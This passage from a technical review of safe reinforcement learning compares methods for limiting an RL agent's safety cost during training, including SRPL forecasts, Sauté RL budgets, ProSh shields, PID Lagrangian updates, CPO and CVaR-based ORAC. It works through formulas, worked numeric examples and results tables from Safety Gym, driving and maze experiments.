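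Safety improved much less in the two Safety Gym tasks. On PointGoal1, CPO's cost fell by about 7%. Episodes there normally last 1,000 steps, so the cost limit of 10 per episode corresponds to 1.0 per 100 steps. Every version in the table exceeded that limit on average over training.

Results also varied a lot between runs. CPO's return in the pen task had a spread of ±1,798 without SRPL and ±1,392 with it. If these are standard deviations over the five seeds, the gain of 3,022 is about three times its standard error and probably real. For the other three methods, the gain in return on this task was smaller than its standard error. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than most of the individual comparisons. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Mani and colleagues tuned several settings for SRPL, while the baselines mostly used settings from public software.

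They also used CPO and CRPO to teach simulated robots to run without falling. SRPL generally improved return, reduced falls, or both. In these tasks and the pen task, they set the cost limit to 0.1 for all versions because policies trained with a limit of zero learned nothing about the task. The experiments therefore don't show that SRPL can overcome over-caution when no violations are allowed.

Even the best agent in the pen task dropped the pen more than 4,600 times while learning. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real hand holding something fragile would need another method. SRPL also gives no guarantee of safety. In contrast, after its fallback policy had trained in a simulator, the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues prevented every violation while a car learned its task.

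### Adding the forecast to an agent with a veto

Mani and colleagues compared SRPL with only one gating method, the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which vetoes actions it rates too risky. They tested the critic on the two Safety Gym tasks for 2 million steps, along with CVPO, an off-policy method for constrained problems that has no veto. The agent with the veto kept to the cost limit better than CVPO but got a lower return.

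This matches the usual complaint about gates, but the two methods differ in much more than the veto. A direct test would compare the same agent with its veto on and off. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found little sign that the critic lowered reward in their own experiments, which used other tasks.

SRPL made the gated agent learn considerably faster with the veto still active, so the veto alone can't account for all of the earlier shortfall. The forecast may have helped the policy propose better actions, or helped the critic judge them more accurately and so block fewer safe ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that a designer can give the policy risk information without removing the gate.

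Mani and colleagues also varied the emphasis on safety in the pen task and with a four-legged running robot. They changed the cost limit for CPO and the initial penalty weight for the agent with the safety critic. Greater emphasis on safety reduced both failures and return for every agent, with or without SRPL. The forecast let an agent have fewer failures at the same return, and it helped most when the safety requirement was strict.

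### What makes the forecast useful

The policy might have benefited from any additional number related to risk. To test this, Mani and colleagues gave CPO three different kinds of forecast:

- The expected chance of reaching an unsafe state under the current policy, as a single number, did not improve performance. CPO already trains a critic that estimates future cost, so this number probably told it nothing new.
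- A full distribution over the number of steps to danger, learned only from the current policy's episodes, did help.
- The same distribution learned from many past policies, which is the standard version of SRPL, helped most.

Both the distribution and the wider range of experience therefore seem to matter. Mani and colleagues add that a forecast based only on the current policy changes whenever the policy does, which makes it harder for the policy to learn from.

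In the driving task, lengthening the horizon improved results up to about 50 steps. Beyond that, results levelled off and then became slightly worse, perhaps because the forecast had become too long. Narrower bins also helped. The main experiments used horizons of 40 or 80 steps.

A forecast with a fixed horizon misses any danger beyond it. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent that enters the track is certain to fail, but the forecast rates the entrance as safe because the accident lies beyond the horizon. Brorholt and colleagues' shield has a similar problem at the crossroads. Mani and colleagues think such cases are not typical of most high-risk agents. Their labels also treat every unsafe event alike, so a light scrape counts as much as a serious crash.

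### New tasks and richer sensors

A forecast of distance to danger might remain useful when the task changes, because hazards are dangerous whatever the robot is trying to do. Mani and colleagues trained a steps-to-cost model on PointButton1 and used it for a new CPO agent on PointGoal1. They first changed the robot's sensor readings so that both tasks had the same format.

With the old model frozen, the new agent learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than an agent without a forecast. But its final performance was worse than with a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1, because the hazards in the two tasks have different layouts. When the old model kept learning on the new task, the agent met the limit sooner than with a fresh model and reached the same final performance. Transferring the policy along with the forecast worked better than transferring the policy alone.

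The frozen forecast helped even when the new task had a different cost limit. The model predicts how far away an unsafe event is, which doesn't depend on how many such events the designer will accept.

A further test on PointGoal1 replaced the simple distance readings of a simulated laser scanner (lidar) with depth images or colour images:

| Sensor | Return, CPO | Return, CPO with SRPL | Cost, CPO | Cost, CPO with SRPL |
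|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Depth images | 3.78 | 9.44 | 1.91 | 1.66 |
| Colour images | 2.54 | 8.13 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

Mani and colleagues conclude that the forecast becomes increasingly important as the observations become more complex, but the absolute gain in return is almost the same for all three sensors, between 5.2 and 5.7 points. The percentage gain grows from about 80% with lidar to 220% with colour images because CPO alone does worse with images.

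The published cost reductions are 20%, 27% and 30%, but the costs themselves fell by only 7%, 13% and 15%. The larger figures match the reduction in the part of the cost above 1.0, which corresponds to the limit.

### A later test on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested SRPL independently on a harder problem. They replayed recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion and nuPlan datasets in a simulator where the other vehicles could react to the car. They trained agents on 5,000 scenes from each dataset with four random seeds, then tested them on 1,000 others. A collision or leaving the road added 2 to the cost.

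Two of their five methods are new here. PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost, and P3O adds a different kind of cost penalty to PPO. The arrows again run from the result without SRPL to the result with it:

| Method | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | nuPlan: success | nuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
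| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| CRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

Only 13 of these 20 averages improved, compared with all 32 in the original experiments. P3O was the only method that improved on every measure. On nuPlan, CRPO got worse on both measures, and TRPO-PID reached its destination more often but its safety cost doubled.

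The CPO result is the most relevant to over-caution, because CPO had some of the largest gains in the original tests. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's tests, the forecast reduced CPO's costs but also its return and success rate, and they conclude that it made CPO more conservative. They suggest that CPO's limit on each policy update may combine badly with the forecast in complex traffic. Over-caution may not fully explain the results, since on Waymo the CPO agent left the road in 21% of scenes with SRPL, up from 16% without it.

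Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant. Their tests compare results across the 1,000 scenes, so they show that the trained agents differ. The tests don't measure how much the results would change with retraining, which matters a good deal with only four seeds.

With small random errors in the lidar readings, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, but adding SRPL kept it below 3 at every error level tested. SRPL's forecast comes from the same faulty readings, but the policy's actions changed less when it had the forecast.

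Results were mixed when agents trained on one dataset drove in the other. SRPL raised the Waymo-trained CPO agent's success on nuPlan from 79% to 83% and reduced its cost from 2.13 to 0.86. But when the CPO agent trained on nuPlan drove in Waymo, SRPL lowered its success from 76% to 72% and raised its cost from 2.12 to 2.63.

### Evidence that agents underestimate cost

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates of the cost critics in CPO and a Lagrangian method with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated costs throughout training and in several environments, which is nearly the opposite of what Mani and colleagues' diagnosis would suggest.

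They attribute this to how agents use noisy cost estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. At least one estimate will be 4 in three cases out of four, so an agent that picks the lower estimate sees an average cost of 4.5. Training then passes this error back to earlier states. Because the critic underestimates the cost of dangerous actions, the agent takes them and violates safety constraints, rather than becoming too cautious. To counter this, Gao and colleagues store unsafe states in memory and add an extra cost to states that resemble them.

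The two findings can both be true because they concern different quantities. The agent on the island had no cost critic. It learned from rewards and penalties combined, and it underestimated the expected return. Mani and colleagues did not measure whether agents in the robot and driving tasks overestimated risk, so SRPL's success there is weak evidence for their diagnosis. A forecast of nearby danger could also help an agent whose cost critic is too optimistic, which would explain the drop in failures and costs at least as well.

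There is also no direct comparison between SRPL and newer methods. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) moves caution into the policy's update rule and tests it on two of the same Safety Gym tasks and two of the same running robots as SRPL. It cites SRPL as earlier work on safe exploration but does not compare its method with it.

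## Giving the policy its remaining safety budget

SRPL gives a policy a forecast of how near danger is. A policy can also receive a running total of the cost it may still incur. Sauté RL, one of the methods that Mani and colleagues extended with their forecast, already provided this total, and a newer method, ProSh, combines it with a shield.

### Counting down from the limit

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add a single number to the policy's observations, the remaining safety budget $z_t$. It starts at the cost limit $d$ and changes after every step:

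$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l}$$

Here $l$ is the cost of the step and $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for costs. Suppose the budget is 10 and the first three steps cost 3, 0 and 4. Without discounting, as in Sootla and colleagues' experiments, the budget after each step is 7, 7 and 3. With $\gamma_l = 0.9$, it would be 7.8, 8.6 and 5.2. These numbers are higher because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them.

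The agent reaches a fork with 3 left in its safety budget. A short cut uses 5 of the budget and earns a reward of 10, while a detour uses none and earns 6, so the agent has to take the detour. If the third step had used none of the budget, the agent would have reached the same fork with 7 left and could have taken the short cut. A policy that observes only the agent's position can't tell these two cases apart. To be sure of staying within the limit, it would have to take the detour every time, giving up 4 points of reward whenever the agent arrived with 7 left.

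Even with 7 left, the agent may be wrong to take the shortcut. If a later shortcut also uses 5 but earns 20 more than its detour, the agent should save its budget for that one.

### A limit on every episode

The policy also needs a reason to respect the budget, so Sauté RL changes the reward:

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & z \ge 0 \\ -n & z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget never recovers, and the agent receives the penalty $n$ on every remaining step. Sootla and colleagues prove that if $n$ is infinite and some policy can avoid the penalty, the best policy for the new reward is also the best one that keeps to the limit almost surely (with probability one, not just on average). The new problem has no separate constraint, so unmodified standard algorithms can solve it once the environment has a wrapper that tracks the budget.

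The penalty has to be finite in a program, so the agent may accept a very small risk. Suppose an action earns 1 extra point and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of overspending the budget with 100 steps to go. With a penalty of $n = 200$ points per step, the expected penalty is 0.2 points, so the action is worth taking. Raising $n$ helps up to a point. In a double-pendulum task, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased that number again, probably because such large penalties disrupted network training.

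In the same task, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the limit on average, but the average was misleading. Their safety costs varied widely because they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL had the best overall performance. In the simpler task of swinging up a single pendulum, Sootla and colleagues added the budget to three standard algorithms, including PPO and SAC, and all three stayed within the limit in every test episode. In the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded it.

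In the double pendulum task, removing the budget from the observations while keeping the penalty made the agent incur much less cost than the limit allowed and perform much worse. Sootla and colleagues suggest that the agent was cautious because it could not observe how much budget remained. There was no gate, so missing information alone can make a policy over-conservative. The change did little harm in the single pendulum task because every episode started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given moment was about the same across episodes.

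The limit is the starting value of an observation, so a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, though they exceeded the limit in a few episodes. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept agents within the limit more reliably.

### When the number changes too late

The remaining budget contains no information about danger until the agent incurs some cost. In the pen task from the previous section, the limit was 0.1 and a drop cost 1, so the budget stays at 0.1 until the hand drops the pen and breaks the limit. In such a task, Sauté RL is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for failure. In the driving task the limit was 1, so a single collision could use up the whole budget.

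Mani and colleagues think this is why Sauté RL did so badly at limiting failures in these two tasks, although they did not test the explanation. Sauté RL kept to the limit best in the Safety Gym tasks, where the limit was 10 and the agent could use up its budget gradually.

The remaining budget reflects past costs, while SRPL forecasts future ones. A car with a budget of 3 left has the same budget in an empty car park as a metre from a wall. Its forecast differs between the two places but doesn't depend on whether the remaining budget is 3 or 10. The budget is exact from the first episode because a program calculates it from the costs, whereas the agent has to learn the forecast from accidents. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) combines the two ideas by defining a separate set of safe states for each remaining budget, so a state may be safe with 7 left and unsafe with 3.

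### Starting with a smaller budget

Sauté RL does not limit violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), introduces Simmer, which starts with a strict safety budget and gradually raises it. The researchers had noticed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of safety cost early in training. One version of Simmer follows a planned schedule and lowers the budget if safety costs run too high. The other uses Q-learning to decide when to raise or lower it.

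Both versions reduced the number of episodes over the limit in the pendulum task. An initial burst of violations remained, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment. Simmer also needs more experience, since the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

They also gave the budget to agents trained under an average limit. A Lagrangian version of PPO had trouble converging on the pendulum task, but with the budget as an extra observation, its average cost almost never exceeded the limit. Both agents used the same default settings, and tuning might have helped the one without the budget. In a finite CMDP, a policy that observes only the state and randomises its choices can be optimal under an average limit if rewards and costs have the same discount factor. The budget therefore probably helped by making the task easier to learn.

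### ProSh: a risk budget with a shield

Sauté RL excludes some policies that a limit on average cost allows. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5, in which the best policy chooses a costly action half the time, and its average cost and average reward are both 0.5. A shield that blocks the costly action rules this policy out. Sauté RL does too, because one possible run costs more than 0.5.

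Their method, ProSh, belongs to both families. The policy observes a risk budget $x$, the cost it may still incur on average, and a shield adjusts the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The policy proposes a probability $P_a$ for each action and an allowance $y_a$ for the expected cost that may follow. A learned backup critic $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the lowest expected cost the agent could achieve after that action. The shield raises any allowance that is below this estimate, then checks whether the average allowance fits the budget:

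$$\sum_a P_a\, y_a \le x$$

If it doesn't, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, $a_b$, with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_a P_a y_a - x}{\sum_a P_a y_a - Q_b(s,a_b)}$$

Suppose the budget is 2 and the policy proposes two actions with equal probability and allowances of 6 and 2. Their average is 4, which exceeds the budget. If the safest action has an estimated cost of 1, then $\lambda = 2/3$, so the agent takes the safest action with probability 2/3 and each proposed action with probability 1/6. This lowers the average to 2. If even the safest action would exceed the budget, the shield always chooses it.

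Mixing the policy's proposed actions with the safest action keeps some of the learning signal that a closest-point projection loses, because the proposed actions usually retain some probability and gradients can pass through the mixture. The signal disappears when the safest action gets all the probability.

After the agent acts, the new budget $x'$ satisfies

$$\gamma_c\, x' = y_a - Q_b(s,a) + \gamma_c\, Q_b(s')$$

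where $Q_b(s')$ is the lowest estimated cost from the next state. Leaving out discounting, an action with an allowance of 6 and a lowest expected cost of 4 has 2 to spare. If the agent is unlucky and lands in a state where the lowest expected cost is 5, its budget becomes 7. If it lands where that cost is 1, its budget becomes 3. The budget can therefore rise after bad luck, since the limit applies only to the average. It also changes with predicted danger before any cost arises, which should help in tasks like the pen task, though Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test one.

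### What ProSh guarantees

Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, the conference version of the work, bound the expected discounted cost of any shielded policy:

$$C(\pi) \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting budget, which must be at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost, and $\Delta_b$ is the critic's largest error in any state. The bound holds throughout training, but it loosens as $\Delta_b$ grows. In the experiments $\gamma_c$ was 0.995, so the second term is $400\,\Delta_b$, and an error of 0.025 in even one state raises the bound from 10 to 20. The error is likely to be largest early in training, and it is hard to measure for a neural network.

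Their optimality result requires a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome. In such an environment, some shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the cost limit, and exceeds that limit by at most $4\Delta_b/(1-\gamma_c)$. This excess disappears as the critic becomes accurate.

When outcomes are random, ProSh's update can allocate the safety budget poorly. In an invented example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, where it can incur up to two units of cost. Each unit earns 10 points in the first room and 1 point in the second. If the average cost is limited to one unit, the best policy incurs two units in the first room and none in the second, for an average of 10 points. ProSh's update leaves the same spare allowance in both rooms, so the agent incurs one unit in each and averages 5.5 points.

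ProSh's predecessor, the ProbShield method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), avoids this loss by dividing the risk among the possible next states, but it needs a model of the environment.

### Six tasks and five other methods

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built ProSh on TD3 and tested it on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds. Two simulated robots had to run or hop fast without exceeding a speed limit. Two others, a simple point robot and a car, had to circle inside a boundary or reach a goal among hazards. The other methods were two versions of TD3 with a cost penalty, Sauté RL with PPO, CPO, and FOCOPS, which like CPO limits cost at each policy update. The results are learning curves:

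| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost during training | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 10 | always below the limit | higher than CPO, FOCOPS and Sauté RL |
| Hopper (hopping) | 10 | always below the limit | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than Sauté RL |
| Point robot, circle | 10 | below the limit after a short start | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than Sauté RL |
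| Car, circle | 10 | below the limit after a short start | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than Sauté RL |
| Point robot, goal | 5 | below the limit only on average | lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car, goal | 5 | below the limit only on average | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

Sauté RL was the only other consistently safe method, but it earned almost no reward in the two goal tasks. CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the limit in every task, so their higher rewards came partly from taking more risk.

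ProSh's advantage over Sauté RL has several possible causes. Sauté RL enforces a stricter rule, and the version tested was trained with PPO, which generally needs more experience than TD3, the algorithm ProSh used. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also chose ProSh's learning rates separately for each task, while the other methods mostly used the default settings from public software. No experiment keeps the risk budget but removes the shield, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

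Average costs can also hide violations in individual episodes. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in one running task, the agent with the lower average cost exceeded its budget more often.

The same team has since extended the approach to rules written in a temporal logic. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that can enforce several probability limits at once, for instance one on collisions and another on running out of power.

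### Tasks that never end

A per-episode budget doesn't apply to a system that runs continuously, such as a wireless transmitter that has to save power while keeping the average delay short. Such systems are usually modeled as average-reward CMDPs, which limit the long-run average cost per step.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the total violation so far, $z$, to the state. Each step has a constraint value $g$ between −1 and 1 that must average at least zero, and $z$ changes to $z - g$. A good step can therefore make up for a bad one. The reward becomes

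$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

$\Phi$ is zero when $z$ is negative. Its slope rises from 0 to a maximum $\Lambda$ as $z$ increases from 0 to a width $W$, then stays constant. With $W = 100$ and $\Lambda = 20$, a further unit of violation adds almost nothing to the penalty at $z = 0$, about 10 points at $z = 50$, and 20 points from $z = 100$ onwards. The proof requires bounded rewards, which rules out Sauté RL's infinite penalty.

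Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except the last, so the agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation. Lagrangian methods adjust their penalty weight during learning, which changes the value of every state and complicates the proofs. In this method, the reward function stays fixed, and the agent can calculate how $z$ will change.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost relative to the best permitted policy and the total violation grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. A run 100 times as long therefore cuts the bound on average violation per step to about a tenth, compared with about a fifth under the $T^{2/3}$ bounds of earlier efficient algorithms. Their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one to reach the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for weakly communicating problems, in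 which the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good.

The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions. The designer must know the rewards and constraint values in advance, along with how much slack the constraint allows and how much long-run values vary between states. Computing time grows as $T^{5/2}$, so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as much computing time. In a small test problem with 32,000 steps, the algorithm had lower regret and fewer violations than the best earlier efficient method. The agent can still violate the constraint while it learns, because the guarantee covers only the total violation.

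## Putting risk into the objective and the policy update

SRPL and Sauté RL change what the policy observes. A designer can instead change the training objective or how each training step updates the policy. Lagrangian methods, CPO and newer methods that focus on rare, high-cost episodes do this. Almost none of them has a gate, so if their agents become over-cautious, something other than a gate must be the cause.

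### A price on cost

In the Lagrangian objective, $J_r - \lambda(J_C - d)$, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward the policy should give up to avoid one unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price. The penalties on filter corrections in the drone experiments had a fixed weight, but a Lagrangian method adjusts $\lambda$ after every round of training:

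$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

With a cost limit of 25 and $K_I = 0.01$, the multiplier rises by 0.1 if the policy's cost per episode is 35 and falls by 0.1 if it is 15.

The Lagrange multiplier tends to overshoot. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls to the limit. The cost then keeps falling, and the policy gives up reward to be safer than the limit requires. Eventually the multiplier drops far enough for the policy to take too many risks again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, and returns could oscillate along with costs.

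A larger $K_I$ makes the multiplier react faster. In one task, raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the oscillations but lowered the final return. The multiplier jumped between extremes, so the policy was often trained almost entirely on reward or almost entirely on cost.

Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering. Their PID rule sets the price from three quantities:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\right)$$

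Here $I$ is the running total of past excess cost, which cannot go below zero, and $J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost in the previous round. The first term reacts to the present excess, and the last raises the penalty while cost is still climbing towards the limit. With a simulated four-legged robot, the first term damped the oscillations and kept returns relatively high, and the last removed the overshoot. TRPO-PID in the SRPL experiments uses this method. Oscillation was still an active research problem when *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposed a more elaborate controller that includes the PID rule as a special case.

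A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state. Some methods instead train a network to output a multiplier for each state, so that the weight is high only in dangerous ones. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network can wrongly penalise safe areas near hazards because it generalises between similar states. The agent on the island had similar difficulty telling inland squares from those by the water.

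### A limit on every update

CPO does not wait for a price to adjust. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, require each new policy to meet the cost limit, as far as the data from the old one can predict. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy, the next one solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

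The advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the old policy's average action. The last condition keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old policy's. This is necessary because the averages are taken over states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit different states.

The prediction can be wrong, so a new policy may exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the excess is at most $G$, the term from the conservative safety critic's bound. At common settings, $G$ is a very loose bound. They also derive an update that would meet the limit exactly, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

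*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning methods, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO and related methods earned rewards close to those of unconstrained agents but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints. The Lagrangian agents struggled to earn any reward with robot arms.

### Limiting the worst episodes

All of these limits apply to the average cost. Suppose 95 of 100 episodes cost nothing and 5 cost 20 each. The mean is 1, which meets a limit of 5 comfortably. The worst ten episodes average 10, however, and the worst five average 20. This average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

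$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du$$

$Z$ is the cost of an episode, and $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean cost. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a stricter limit because the average then covers only the highest-cost episodes.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), a method by Yang, Simão and colleagues, adds such a limit to SAC. As McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, WCSAC solves a Lagrangian problem in which CVaR replaces the average cost:

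$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\left(Q_{C,\alpha}(s,a) - d\right)\right]$$

To estimate $Q_{C,\alpha}$, the cost critic predicts a range of possible costs instead of one average. For the 90% point of the range, the training loss counts an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which moves the prediction to where about 90% of outcomes fall below it. WCSAC then averages the predictions at the top of the range.

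An appendix to *Sauté RL* shows how much this can matter. Sootla and colleagues recorded costs while a simulated car learned to reach goals among hazards:

| Method | Return | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with PID rule | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

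The CVaR version cut average cost by 94% and return by less than 7%, although the worst 1% of its episodes each had a cost of 39 or more. Unlike Stooke and colleagues, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the PID rule and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also adjusts the multiplier based on the measured CVaR of whole episodes, which gives a stronger signal than the average when accidents are rare. The method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with competitive returns.

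### Over-caution without a gate

A CVaR limit can also stop an agent from finding a good policy. McCarthy and colleagues showed this in GuardedMaze, a small grid with two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a cell that costs 2 in most episodes and 20 if a guard is there, which the agent cannot observe in advance. The long route always costs 4. The short route meets a limit of 5 on average cost, since it averages 4.7 if the guard appears in 15% of episodes and 3.8 if it appears in 10%. But the worst 5% of trips on the short route cost 20, so limiting the average cost of those trips to 5 leaves only the long route.

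A Lagrangian version of SAC with an ordinary limit on average cost always took the short route. WCSAC should have learned the long one, but in many runs it took neither and never reached the goal, although nothing was blocking its actions. McCarthy and colleagues think that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored too little to correct the estimate. This would be the same loop as in the example of the robot and the ramp, except that the policy itself avoids the route instead of being vetoed. However, they do not report the critic's estimates, and primacy bias could produce similar behaviour.

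Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), changes only how the agent explores. The policy still learns from WCSAC's cautious objective, but a second, more hopeful rule chooses the actions during training. It uses several critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of missing data:

$$\hat{Q}_R = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R, \qquad \hat{Q}_C = \mu_C - \beta_C\,\sigma_C, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat{Q}_C)\right)$$

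Here $\mu$ is the mean of the critics' estimates and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. ORAC shifts the policy's average action in the direction that increases $\hat{Q}_R - \bar\lambda\,\hat{Q}_C$, and the shift shrinks to zero by the end of training.

For instance, two cost critics might put the worst-case cost of the long route at 4 and 8. The average of 6 is over the limit of 5, so WCSAC would avoid the route. The standard deviation is 2, so with $\beta_C = 2$, the value used in the maze, ORAC's optimistic estimate is $6 - 2 \times 2 = 2$. This is below the limit, so the weight on cost drops by 3 and the agent becomes more likely to try the route. If both critics had predicted 6, the estimate would have stayed at 6. ORAC therefore helps when the critics' predictions differ, but it can't correct an error they share.

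McCarthy and colleagues trained each method ten times for 500,000 steps:

| Method | Runs that learned the long route, guard in 15% of episodes | Guard in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with average limit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ORAC | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With ten runs per method, either improvement alone could be luck, but together they are fairly convincing. McCarthy and colleagues also placed a small bonus in a corner of the maze to draw the agents along the long route, which early versions had explored too little.

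The benefit was smaller in more ordinary tasks. The next table covers two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10. The percentage after each method is the share of worst episodes its limit covers, and "worst cost" is the average cost over those episodes. For SAC, which limits only the average cost, "worst cost" is the average over the worst 50% of episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1: reward | Average cost | Worst cost | PointButton1: reward | Average cost | Worst cost |
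|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with average limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC, 50% | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, 50% | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, 25% | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, 25% | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

WCSAC was hardly over-cautious at the 50% level, since it cut average cost by about two thirds in both tasks and lost only 4% of the reward in one and 3% in the other. The SAC agent earned more reward, but its costs were well over the limit. ORAC's advantages are mostly within the variation between runs, and they depend on the amount of optimism. In PointButton1, ORAC met the limit with $\beta_C = 1$ but exceeded it with 0.5 and 1.5. The WCSAC in this table is also a modified version, because the original critic exceeded the limits in these tasks.

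In a third task, CityLearn, the agent must heat and cool a building cheaply while keeping enough energy in a battery for random power cuts. The average cost in the worst 5% of months may not exceed 720. WCSAC met this limit with a reward of −1,418, and ORAC met it with −1,299, a difference of nearly three standard errors. SAC with an average limit earned −606, but even its average cost, 773, exceeded 720. ORAC therefore recovered about 15% of the reward that WCSAC gave up. Preparing for power cuts must account for some of the remaining gap, but the experiment cannot show how much.

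ORAC does not promise safety during training. An agent that tries doubtful routes will sometimes find that the cautious estimate was right.

### Learning from a slightly worse policy

While CVaR deals with bad outcomes that arise by chance in the environment, SHAPO (sharpness-aware policy optimization), a later method from the group that developed SRPL, deals with the agent's lack of knowledge. Early in training, a policy has learned from little data, and a small change in its weights might replace a safe action with one that causes an accident. Mani and colleagues therefore work out how to improve the policy as if it were slightly worse than it seems.

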